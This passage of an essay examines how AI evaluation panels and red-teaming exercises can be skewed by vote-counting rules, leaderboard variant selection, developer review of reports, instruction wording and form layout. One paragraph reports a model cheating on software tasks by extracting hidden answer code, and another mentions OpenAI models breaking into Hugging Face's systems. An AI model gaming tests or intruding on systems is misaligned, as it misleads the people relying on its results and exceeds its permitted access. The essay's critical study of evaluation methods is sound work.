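JAD groups wrote down each disagreement as well as its resolution, so later readers could see that there had been a dispute and what the losing side's position was.

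These checks can fail when people produce a lot of text quickly. In the two electronic sessions where analysts settled the disagreements afterward, they first had to find them scattered through what the groups had typed. One session had 21 users and just over two hours of working time, and the other had 11 users and lasted four days. Carmel and colleagues worried about losing conflicts in "a mountain of (electronic) text". A user who had typed an objection couldn't tell whether the analyst had overruled it or missed it.

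The software doesn't fully explain this, because two military groups used the same system and took specific steps to document and resolve their conflicts. The study also didn't compare the analysts' versions with what the users had wanted, so it is unclear how much harm the changes did. But most AI panels resemble those two electronic sessions more than a room with charts on the wall, because someone else interprets the text after the panelists have left.

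### Three failure rates from one set of votes

When panelists vote, the recorder has less room to choose words, but someone still has to choose a rule for combining the votes. Suppose ten raters judge 100 answers from a chatbot. Three of them mark the same 40 answers unsafe, and nobody objects to the other 60. Under majority rule, none of the answers count as unsafe, but if one objection is enough, 40 do.

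| Rule | Unsafe answers, with all ten raters | Expected figure with three of the ten, drawn at random for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count an answer as unsafe if a majority says so | 0% | 7% |
| Average the raters' votes | 12% | 12% |
| Count an answer as unsafe if any rater says so | 40% | 28% |

The average is 12% because the raters cast 120 "unsafe" votes (40 × 3) out of 1,000. If the organizer saved money by having only three raters judge each answer, the majority figure would rise and the any-rater figure would fall (last column), even though the answers and everyone's opinions of them stayed the same.

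The best rule depends on why the raters disagree. If the three objectors are the only pharmacists on the panel and the answers contain dangerous doses, a majority vote lets the other seven overrule the experts. If the three misread the instructions, the any-rater rule fails 40 answers because of one misunderstanding. That rule would also fail about 18% of safe answers if each of ten raters independently flagged 2% of them by accident.

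The choice of rule can change which chatbot looks safer. A second chatbot with ten answers that every rater calls unsafe and 90 that no rater does would score 10% under all three rules. The first chatbot would then look safer by majority vote (0%) but more dangerous by the average (12%) or the any-rater rule (40%). An organizer who chose the rule after seeing the votes could choose the result without changing any votes.

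Deciding which results count has a similar effect. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*. This is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

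This was an automated test with no human panel, but red-teaming contests have the same problem when an attack works in a way the organizers didn't intend. METR published all three figures, explained that its standard method gave the lowest, and warned that none was a robust measurement. Readers who saw only one figure could not have known how much the result depended on the counting rule.

### Twenty-seven variants and one published score

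Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is probably the best-known rating panel in AI. Visitors to its website type a prompt, get answers from two models whose names are hidden, and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on about two million of these contests. It found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model under code names and published only the best score. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google, and found none from academic labs.

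Honest voting and accurate recording by Arena would not prevent this kind of steering. A score depends partly on luck, because different visitors would have voted slightly differently. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, their scores will differ only by luck, and the company publishes the highest.

If the luck in each score follows a normal distribution, the highest of 27 independent scores is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true value. The standard deviation measures how much one model's score would vary from one set of voters to another.

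| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 5 points | Gain if it is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

The gain grows slowly after the first few variants, so a limit of ten would still leave more than three-quarters of the gain from 27.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069. On the usual scale for such scores, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes, but the leaderboard was so crowded that four other models ranked between the copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

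The paper's simulations are less convincing. In one place the paper estimates that testing ten variants gains about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 gains about 50. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began investigating because Arena seemed to be showing their own model to too few voters.

### Arena's reply and the "preliminary" label

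Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the confidence intervals for the two Aya copies, roughly 21 points either way, are ordinary 95% intervals, the standard deviation would be about 11 points. With a standard deviation in that range, luck alone would have given Meta an advantage of between 10 and 22 points, much less than the 100 in the simulation but possibly enough to gain several places.

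Arena also pointed out that the intervals for the two copies overlapped, so the gap between them was within the expected noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its best score takes advantage of that noise.

Arena made a better argument when it said that private testing helps companies find their best models, which is good for everyone. Suppose luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, but the variants also differ in real quality with a standard deviation of 20. The best of 27 would then score about 45 points above the average variant, with about 36 of those points coming from real quality and nine from luck.

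Users benefit from this only if the company releases the variant that the voters liked. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They made more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results public and said they would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

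Arena responded to the charge of favoritism by saying that any company could test unreleased models and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in early 2025. But if smaller labs didn't know they could do this, as Singh and colleagues suspected, the large companies would still have had an advantage.

The researchers wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena instead promised to mark some scores as provisional. The label, "preliminary", appeared on September 18, 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It applies to a model that Arena first tested anonymously, until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena had originally proposed requiring 2,000 new votes, and only for companies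 that tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule it adopted covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

Fresh votes help more if Arena leaves out the old ones. If 3,000 private votes gave a model an 11-point advantage, adding 3,000 new votes to the same average would only halve that advantage. Basing the score on the new votes alone would remove it immediately. Arena can do this. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, though it didn't say why.

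Companies can still choose among private results. Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets them test several unreleased variants, see the scores privately and withdraw a variant during testing. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Under both versions, Arena won't stop tests of released models and always publishes their scores. A company that gives the public early access to a model through the site must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These requirements would make another case like Llama 4 less likely.

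Any company that pays for several panels could do the same. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is 12%, and panels' estimates are typically off by about three percentage points in either direction. A company that commissions five panels and publishes the most favorable result would report about 8.5% on average. Giving each panel a silent recorder wouldn't prevent this, because all five records would accurately describe what happened in their panels.

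### When the developer has to approve the report

A company may be able to change or block an evaluation result even when there is only one and it can't choose among several. According to a notice in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication because METR had seen confidential information. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice.

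METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidential material, and that it hadn't changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed from METR's report on GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of these sounds like an attempt to hide a bad result, and Sato also said that the conclusions and tone hadn't changed, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the original text. A company's right to block publication can also influence an evaluator even if the company never uses it, since leaving out a sentence is easier than arguing about it with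 the company's lawyers. There is no sign that METR left anything out for this reason, but it would be hard to detect.

Other arrangements give the evaluator more freedom. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval, but METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, but the investigators explained how significant the removals were.

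Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators full editorial control. The developer would see the report before publication and have a limited time to point out factual errors. It could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. The evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. The two sides could publish unresolved disagreements. The developer would then explain separately which recommendations it planned to follow and why it rejected the others.

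In the example of the 100 chatbot answers, the developer could correct a report that said the chatbot had recommended 500 milligrams when the log showed 50. It could also remove a prompt that would help someone make a weapon, but it couldn't remove the 12% average or insist on a majority vote. If it thought the three objectors had misread the instructions, it could publish that argument next to the finding.

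Much would depend on how sensitive information is defined. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let companies remove commercially sensitive material. A company could argue that this includes a high failure rate, because publishing it would hurt business. The ban on removing findings because they are unfavorable should cover this case, but someone would have to settle the dispute.

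Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block all the findings, as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place, and when. They acknowledge that this might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they want guarantees that developers can't block findings. Their position seems right, at least for panels whose results a company intends to use as evidence of safety. A company with an exit clause could hire evaluators repeatedly and block all but the favorable reports, although a list of blocked assessments would make readers suspicious.

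These proposals are for evaluators who work inside a company and see its secrets. An ordinary rating panel sees only a model's answers, so the developer has much less reason to ask for the power to remove material. Giving the developer a week to correct factual errors would usually be enough.

### Choosing among the remedies

Publishing every vote, without the raters' names, would probably help a rating panel most. Readers could then calculate all three failure rates in the example, regardless of which one the organizer preferred. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can check its work. But readers can't learn about panels the company kept private from a complete log of one panel, so the organizer would also have to announce each panel before it starts and account for it afterward. Red-teaming logs are harder to publish because they may contain attacks that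 still work.

Fixing the counting rule in advance prevents an organizer from choosing the most flattering one, but it can also preserve a bad rule. On September 30, 2026, Arena changed how it measures an AI agent's response to correction. The old score counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena explained the problem publicly and promised to publish recalculated scores for earlier results. An organizer can get most of the benefit of both fixing a rule and being able to change it by naming one main rule beforehand, reporting the others beside it, and publishing old and new figures together if the rule changes.

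JAD's remedy is to have participants confirm the text, which is most useful when panelists write rather than vote. The experts who graded work for OpenAI's GDPval, for example, could have checked whether the automated process had put their reasons in the right categories. Confirmation is better at catching misquotation than at catching selective reporting. All ten raters in the example could honestly confirm the sentence "no answer was judged unsafe by a majority", even though three of them thought 40 answers were dangerous.

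The three raters in the minority need a place to record their dissent. They could explain in a short note that they objected to the doses, which would give readers much more information than a figure of 12%. Raters who work alone don't know that they are in a minority, so the organizer would have to tell them once the votes were final. The organizer should also keep their names from the developer.

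Editorial control by the evaluators matters most when the developer is paying and the report will be public. It protects them from the developer, but readers also need protection from evaluators who want a dramatic result. Publishing votes and dissenting notes helps provide that, so it works better alongside editorial control.

An organizer could also measure how much the choice of writer affects readers' conclusions, to help decide whether to pay for a separate recorder. The organizer would give the same anonymous votes and comments to several of the developer's staff and several outsiders, and ask each to write a one-page summary. Other people would each read one summary and estimate how often the chatbot gave unsafe answers. If estimates varied widely between the outsiders' summaries, the choice of writer would matter even when the writer had no stake in the result. If the staff's summaries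 consistently led to lower estimates than the outsiders' did, the organizer would have a good reason to keep the developer away from the first draft.

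## How instructions and preparation steer a panel before it starts

JAD barred facilitators from adding content during the workshop, but they had usually shaped the content beforehand. IBM's manual gave session leaders a script and forms with specific questions to ask while they prepared. According to Rush, leaders used the answers to get some idea of what the workshop would produce, and built them into the script. Rush says leaders therefore "were not completely neutral".

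Suppose a leader learns from these early questions that a warehouse's main problem is late deliveries. Much of the script will probably be about deliveries, and one of the sample screens may have a box for the delivery date. A clerk who worries more about damaged stock might never find a natural moment to mention it. The leader can follow the rule throughout the session and still narrow what the group talks about.

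The sponsor's influence over the scope was at least visible, because participants could read the scope document beforehand and object to it. Rush doesn't mention anyone publishing the script.

A prepared agenda can also be wrong. In 1985, on Rush's first job as an independent consultant, the original JAD agenda didn't fit the system the group was designing. Rush struggled with it and then worked out a different process. A rater alone at a screen can't change an unsuitable form halfway through, and may not realize it is unsuitable.

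JAD trainers later taught facilitators to stay neutral and left the analysis to analysts. This extended role separation to the preparation and probably made facilitators more neutral. But an analyst who prepares the questions influences the answers about as much as a session leader who prepares them.

### Instructions in 228 works on red-teaming

On an AI panel, most of the preparation ends up in the written instructions. To find out how much these vary, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 about exercises with human attackers and 190 about automated methods. They identified thirteen differences. Four concern the text itself: how specific a risk it names, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. Another four are the participants' expertise, their role, their incentives and whether they work at the same time. The rest are the system under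 attack, the limits on conduct, the method of judging success, the reporting format, and the time and other resources.

The red-teaming exercises in the review lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some gave participants no definition of what would count as harmful, while others gave them several categories with criteria for each. The review covers only public reports, some of which mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

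### Software in place of red-teamers

Feffer and colleagues then tested whether such differences change the results. They started with five real sets of instructions for human participants from exercises at Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set in nine versions, which targeted physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy at three levels of detail, from the general area down to one specific harm. This produced 45 sets of instructions.

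The same language model then played the red-teamer. It wrote 100 attacks for each set of instructions, an automated procedure refined the attacks, and each one went to five target models. That made 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 were valid. A different model scored every answer on a 10-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

| Instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
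| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Naming a general area of harm | 18.3% |
| Naming a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Naming one specific harm as well | 17.3% |

The last three rows are the most trustworthy, because the researchers assigned the level of detail themselves and applied every level to every text. The overall differences are only about two percentage points, but the differences within individual kinds of harm are larger. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate for psychological harm fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. For the other two kinds of harm, it only fell.

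The researchers did not assign length, examples or definitions separately. They recorded the length of each rewritten text, while examples and definitions came with the original.

| Original text | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 73 | No | No |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes |
| Gray Swan | 159 | No | No |
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No |
| UK AISI | 373 | Yes | Yes |

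So the difference between instructions with and without examples is a difference between two original texts and the other three. There are ten ways to pick two texts out of five, so even if examples made no difference, a randomly chosen pair would have the highest average success rate one time in ten.

UK AISI's text is also counted in both the group with examples and the group with definitions, so the two groups differ only in that the first includes Anthropic's text and the second includes Meta's. If each text produced about the same number of valid attempts, attacks based on Anthropic's text succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than attacks based on Meta's (2 × (21.7 − 15.1)). Meta's text told people to avoid clearly offensive wording and to keep messages under about 30 words. Either restriction could explain a low success rate, even if the definitions had no effect.

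The result for length is also fragile, because long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the raw figures but worse after the researchers adjusted for the other properties. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other features of the original texts may explain part of these effects. They repeated the work with a more advanced model, first as attacker and then as target, and found the same main patterns. The patterns therefore don't depend on one weak attacker, but the repeat doesn't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the texts that contained them.

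They also used their statistical model to compare how much the kind of harm and the target model affect the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A typical shift (one standard deviation) in the kind of harm multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical shift in the target model multiplied them by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, the first shift would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

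Feffer and colleagues infer that choosing what to look for matters nearly as much as choosing which model to test. That fits their data, but three kinds of harm and five models are very few for estimating a typical shift. If they were random samples from all the harms and models an organizer might choose, rough 95% intervals would run from 1.1 to 3.8 for harms and from 1.2 to 2.2 for models, so either choice could easily matter more than the other.

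The experiment's biggest limitation is that no people took part. Language models can react strongly to meaningless formatting, whereas people skim, forget and improvise. The researchers say that simulations can't replace studies with human participants. Their experiment is good evidence that rewriting instructions can change how often automated attacks succeed, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether an extra example would help a human panel find more.

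### Examples that people copy

Older work on crowdworkers suggests that examples can narrow what people produce. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 sets of questions for testing language models, all written by crowdworkers who had read instructions containing a few examples. For each set, they identified the most common pattern of words in the examples and then looked for it in the crowdworkers' questions.

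On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the questions people wrote. In one set, about the duration of events, all the examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions people wrote, although "for how much time" would have worked as well. In another set, about 36% of the examples asked for a name, compared with nearly 60% of the questions people wrote.

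Some of the patterns, such as "what is", would be common in almost any set of questions, so the averages probably overstate how much people copied. A comparison in two of the sets is more convincing, because the dominant pattern was much rarer when the instructions contained no examples.

If examples help red-teamers break a model but also lead them to try similar things, a panel could report more failures while covering fewer kinds, which is a reason to be careful with a high success rate. The test questions in Parmar and colleagues' study had a related problem, because models tended to score better on questions that followed the pattern. The models were small by today's standards, and the gap was already narrower for the larger ones, at about 3% compared with 7% for the smaller ones.

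Adding more examples may not help. There were relatively many examples in the sets where the pattern was even more common in crowdworkers' work than in the instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each person a different random selection from a varied pool, so that any copying at least varies from person to person.

### The layout of a form

The form that raters fill in can subtly affect them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form that asked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, and each version covered the same 3,000 tweets.

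| Version of the form | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Separate screens, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Separate screens, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

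The highest figure for hate speech is a quarter higher than the lowest, though the tweets and definitions were the same. If the tweets had been a chatbot's answers, one company could have reported a failure rate of 27% and another 34% for the same system. The single-screen version gave the lowest figure for both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect that this version is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. An organizer could therefore understate a model's faults by choosing the most convenient form.

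Asking for extra work can have a similar effect. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half did. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer.

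Many safety rating forms could favor the developer by requiring raters to explain "unsafe" but letting them click "safe" without giving a reason. The organizer can avoid this by requiring a reason for either answer, just as OpenAI had GDPval's graders explain each ranking.

Beck and colleagues found that whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. An unlucky run of bad answers at the start of a rating session may therefore do little harm. This result doesn't carry over to practice items, because there the organizer tells raters which answers are correct.

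### Questions, training and a conversation

Researchers who train AI systems sometimes want to influence raters. Many systems learn from people's choices between two pieces of behavior, and the training algorithm relies on an assumption about how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit that assumption.

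In one study, participants compared two routes that a vehicle could take through a simple game. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second chose the path with "better immediate outcomes", and a third chose the path that "reflects better decision-making". A route that collects a coin but heads away from the goal might have the better immediate outcome but reflect worse decision-making. Compared with the neutral question, asking about outcomes moved people's choices slightly in the intended direction, while asking about decisions had no statistically significant effect.

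Training had a clearer effect. In a separate experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two measures, practiced it with feedback and then answered a matching question. Training in either measure moved people's choices toward it. These groups had only nine or ten people each, and the statistical tests compared individual choices rather than people, so the results are less certain than they look. They still suggest that an organizer who publishes the question but not the training may leave out the more influential part.

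A follow-up shows that a question's effect on people's answers is hard to predict. The researchers added chance to the game and asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The question significantly increased agreement with a different measure than the one they intended. A well-meaning organizer could make the same mistake and never discover it.

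Preparation can also change ratings without teaching raters a standard. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate social media posts that were hateful only on some readings. Before rating, 60 read a short, neutral story about a public dispute, talked with a chatbot about their own experience of such matters and received a written summary of what they had said. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

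The people who had the conversation gave the posts an average harm score of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others. They called 17.3% of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% for the others. The conversation may have reminded many of them of something relevant. They may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm, which psychologists call a *demand effect*.

Munir and colleagues argue against the second explanation because people who had the conversation also disagreed with each other more. But a hint that only some people followed would increase disagreement too. The researchers chose posts that people were likely to judge differently depending on their backgrounds, so the effect on ordinary chatbot answers would probably be smaller. They warn that someone could use such a conversation to "manufacture a desired label distribution". On an AI panel, a developer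 could do this with a warm-up about how annoying chatbots are when they refuse harmless requests.

### The case for telling people what to look for

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) make a good case for detailed instructions. They point out that red-teamers who can attack anything tend to choose familiar or easy faults, so a large open-ended exercise may find the same few problems many times. People also draw on their own lives, so a panel of similar people will miss faults that mainly affect others.

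STAR's remedy was to give each red-teamer instructions that software had assembled at random. They specified, for example, which rule the chatbot should break and which demographic group the attack should concern. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way. The researchers then sorted a sample of these conversations into 20 themes, along with samples from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming, DEF CON and real conversations that users had flagged.

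| Source of the conversations | Largest theme | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias, especially about women | 25% |
| Anthropic | Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and questions about AI training | 18% |
| Flags from real users | Advice and recommendations | 30% |

The themes of STAR's attacks followed its instructions, which concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes. But the detailed instructions did not spread the attacks more evenly across themes. The three largest themes made up 56% of STAR's sample, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The three exercises also used different people and systems, so instructions can't explain every difference between them. Weidinger and colleagues judged from a map of the conversations that STAR's were less tightly clustered, and that could still be true of the conversations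 within each theme.

Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations real users flagged but less than 1% of the red-teaming ones, which suggests that all three exercises largely missed a common complaint. Red-teamers may have been right to ignore poor recommendations and concentrate on worse harms, but readers can still learn little from any of these exercises about how often a chatbot lets people down.

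Choosing a subject is a legitimate part of an organizer's job, and it is better to do it deliberately than to leave it to whatever red-teamers think of first. The choice becomes a problem when the limits are hidden or the conclusions go beyond them. JAD avoided both problems because its scope document was published and the resulting specification was presented as covering only that scope.

Readers can't always tell from a panel's published instructions whether the company steered it away from a known weakness. Suppose a company asks pharmacists to check a chatbot's advice on doses, side effects and allergies, and publishes this instruction in full. It may have left out drug interactions because another panel covered them last month, or because its own tests showed that the chatbot handles them badly. The published text would be the same in both cases, so readers would also need a list of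 the topics the company considered and dropped, with its reasons and any earlier results.

The form's layout is harder to correct for than the panel's scope. Readers can adjust their conclusions if they know that a panel covered only medical advice, but knowing that both questions appeared on one screen doesn't tell them how many points to add. None of the five versions in the hate speech experiment is obviously the neutral one, either. The published number can depend on a layout choice that nobody thought about, even if the organizer isn't hiding anything.

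### What an organizer can do about it

Publishing the instructions, as Feffer and colleagues propose, takes little effort. The organizer should include the training, practice items and screenshots, since these can matter as much as the wording. If the instructions are too dangerous to print, the list of thirteen differences is a useful guide for describing them, though none of the thirteen clearly covers the order of the questions.

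An outside author is most useful for deciding the scope, because someone with no stake in the chatbot has no reason to leave out drug interactions. The author may know less about how people use the system, as Gray Swan's organizers recognized when they asked AI companies to help design realistic scenarios. So the company could supply facts and suggest topics in writing, and the author would publish each suggestion with the decision on it.

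Independence does much less to reduce the influence of wording and layout. The five versions in the hate speech experiment produced figures that differed by almost seven points, although the researchers had no apparent reason to want a high or low figure.

Assigning several versions at random deals with this better. In the hate speech experiment, an organizer could have reported an average of 30%, with a range from 27% to 34% depending on the version, which would have shown readers how much the form mattered. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large between two versions, an organizer would need about 730 independent judgments on each. But judgments by the same rater aren't independent. If each rater judges 50 answers and the correlation between one rater's judgments is 0.05, each version needs 3.45 times as many judgments (the design effect), which takes about 51 raters.

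A small red team can't measure the effect this way, but it can use different versions to keep everyone from copying the same examples. Random versions vary only as much as their author allows. STAR's instructions came in many combinations, but the rules that red-teamers had to break all came from a company's content policy, so no version would have included an attack on something the policy didn't mention.

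An open-ended period before the scripted one could catch such omissions. It has to come first, because people can't forget a list of topics once they have read it. In a two-day red-teaming exercise, the organizer might give people the first morning to look for anything that worries them, with only safety rules and a description of the system. If they find 20 faults and five fit none of the script's categories, the organizer learns that the script is too narrow in time to extend it. Rush's change of agenda in 1985 was a similar correction.

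None of these experiments tested an outside author or an open-ended start, so the case for both rests on reasoning. Weidinger and colleagues' concern about familiar faults applies to the open period, so it should supplement the script rather than replace it. The open period also takes time from the scripted work, and people may be tired by the end. An exercise limited to one session should probably keep the script and add a category for faults the script doesn't mention.

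The open period and the extra category both need someone to decide whether an unexpected fault counts. If that person works for the developer, the company could give the panel open instructions and then reject any faults it didn't want to hear about. The outsider who wrote the scope would be a better judge, using severity criteria they had also written before the panel began.

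## Whether withholding information works better than asking for neutrality

JAD facilitators generally knew what the sponsor wanted and promised not to let it affect the session. They could keep that promise only if they noticed when they were favoring the sponsor, and the SEC thought auditors often wouldn't notice their own bias. Blinding hides which chatbot is the sponsor's, so it doesn't depend on self-control.

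### One session, run three ways

Suppose a company called Larch wants to know whether pharmacists prefer its new chatbot to a rival's. A technician collects the chatbots' answers, and twelve pharmacists each read 50 pairs and mark the better answer in each. A facilitator explains the task and takes questions, and an analyst counts the votes. In a *single-blind* session, the pharmacists don't know which chatbot wrote which answer. In a *double-blind* session, the facilitator doesn't know either.

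| Who knows which chatbot wrote an answer? | Open | Single-blind | Double-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | Yes | No | No |
| Facilitator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technician | Yes | Yes | Yes, but never meets the panel |
| Analyst | Yes | Yes | Preferably not until the count is final |

In the single-blind version, the facilitator knows whose answer is being discussed and can help Larch without meaning to. Suppose a pharmacist asks whether a missing warning about alcohol matters. The facilitator might reply "use your own judgment" if the answer is Larch's, but "some people would call that serious" if it is the rival's. JAD's rules allow either reply, and the facilitator may sincerely believe that both are neutral. A facilitator in the double-blind version might be just as inconsistent, but the inconsistency wouldn't systematically help Larch.

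The technician also has to put Larch's answer on the left or right at random for each pair. Otherwise anyone who recognized Larch's answer in one pair would know which answer was Larch's in all the others.

### Good subjects and hopeful experimenters

The theory behind blinding comes largely from psychologists who worried about their own experiments. In 1962, Martin Orne argued that participants don't just react to what the experimenter shows them. According to *Low Hopes, High Expectations* (Klein, Doyen and colleagues, 2012), Orne thought participants had a "real stake" in an experiment's success and looked for clues to its hypothesis so they could be good subjects. He called these clues *demand characteristics*, and the change in behavior they cause is a demand effect. Larch's logo on the consent form would be one such clue.

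Robert Rosenthal studied the experimenters instead. *Interpersonal expectancy effects* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1978) defines an expectancy effect as experimenters' tendency to get the results they expect because they helped produce them. The paper reviews 345 experiments in eight areas, including reaction times, inkblot tests and animal learning. Animals can't guess a hypothesis, so an expectancy effect on them would have to come from how people treat them. A facilitator could likewise influence pharmacists who don't know what Larch wants.

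Psychologists have argued about the size of these effects ever since, and some attempts to repeat Rosenthal's basic experiment failed. The results may be mixed partly because it is hard to give people an expectation on purpose. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combined 18 experiments in which researchers tried to raise teachers' hopes for pupils picked at random. The better the teachers already knew the pupils, the less the pupils' IQ scores changed, presumably because those teachers didn't believe the researchers. If so, some of the small effects came from failed attempts to create an expectation, and they don't show that real expectations are harmless, such as those an engineer already has after a year of work on Larch's chatbot.

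A later experiment on walking speed suggests how experimenters might pass their expectations on to participants. In 1996, John Bargh and two colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the study with automatic timing and a larger sample, and found no such effect. They then led half of their experimenters to expect slow walking and half to expect the opposite. The effect appeared only when the experimenters expected it. Klein and colleagues suggest that those experimenters may have moved and spoken more slowly, and that participants copied them without realizing it. This may not explain the original result, because Bargh's experimenters reportedly didn't know which words people had read. Asking experimenters like Klein's to be neutral might have achieved little, since they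 probably thought they already were.

Klein and colleagues also explain why a facilitator's expectations are worse than most of their other habits. A facilitator who expects one chatbot to win can change the gap between the two chatbots' scores, while a gloomy one may lower both scores by about the same amount, which adds error but barely affects the gap.

### Telling people what the researcher hopes for

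More recent researchers have measured demand effects by creating them deliberately. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) ran seven online experiments in which about 19,000 people did one of eleven standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest. Some participants read a weak message that said "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give or invest more than they normally would. Others were told that they were expected to give or invest less. A strong version told some people they would "do us a favor" by giving more, and others that they would do so by giving less.

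The groups that read the two weak messages differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, ranging from almost nothing in an unpaid typing-style effort task to 0.29 in a trust game. The strong messages produced an average gap of 0.6. So people will change their behavior somewhat to please a researcher who asks outright, but telling them what the researcher expects usually has little effect.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less effect in five online surveys of more than 12,000 people. They repeated five well-known political science experiments and told some participants the hypothesis beforehand. In one, they said they expected people to choose news from outlets friendly to their own party. Knowing the hypothesis did not make people more likely to confirm it. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, a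 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis increased one experiment's effect by 14 percentage points and another's by about five, but the bonus did nothing in samples from a survey company.

One explanation is that participants weren't paying attention. Many couldn't pick out the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it, and Mummolo and Peterson themselves suggest that inattention protects surveys from demand effects. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes a blunter version of this argument to a researcher named Sood. Careless raters may be hard to steer, but they are also poor at finding a dangerous dose.

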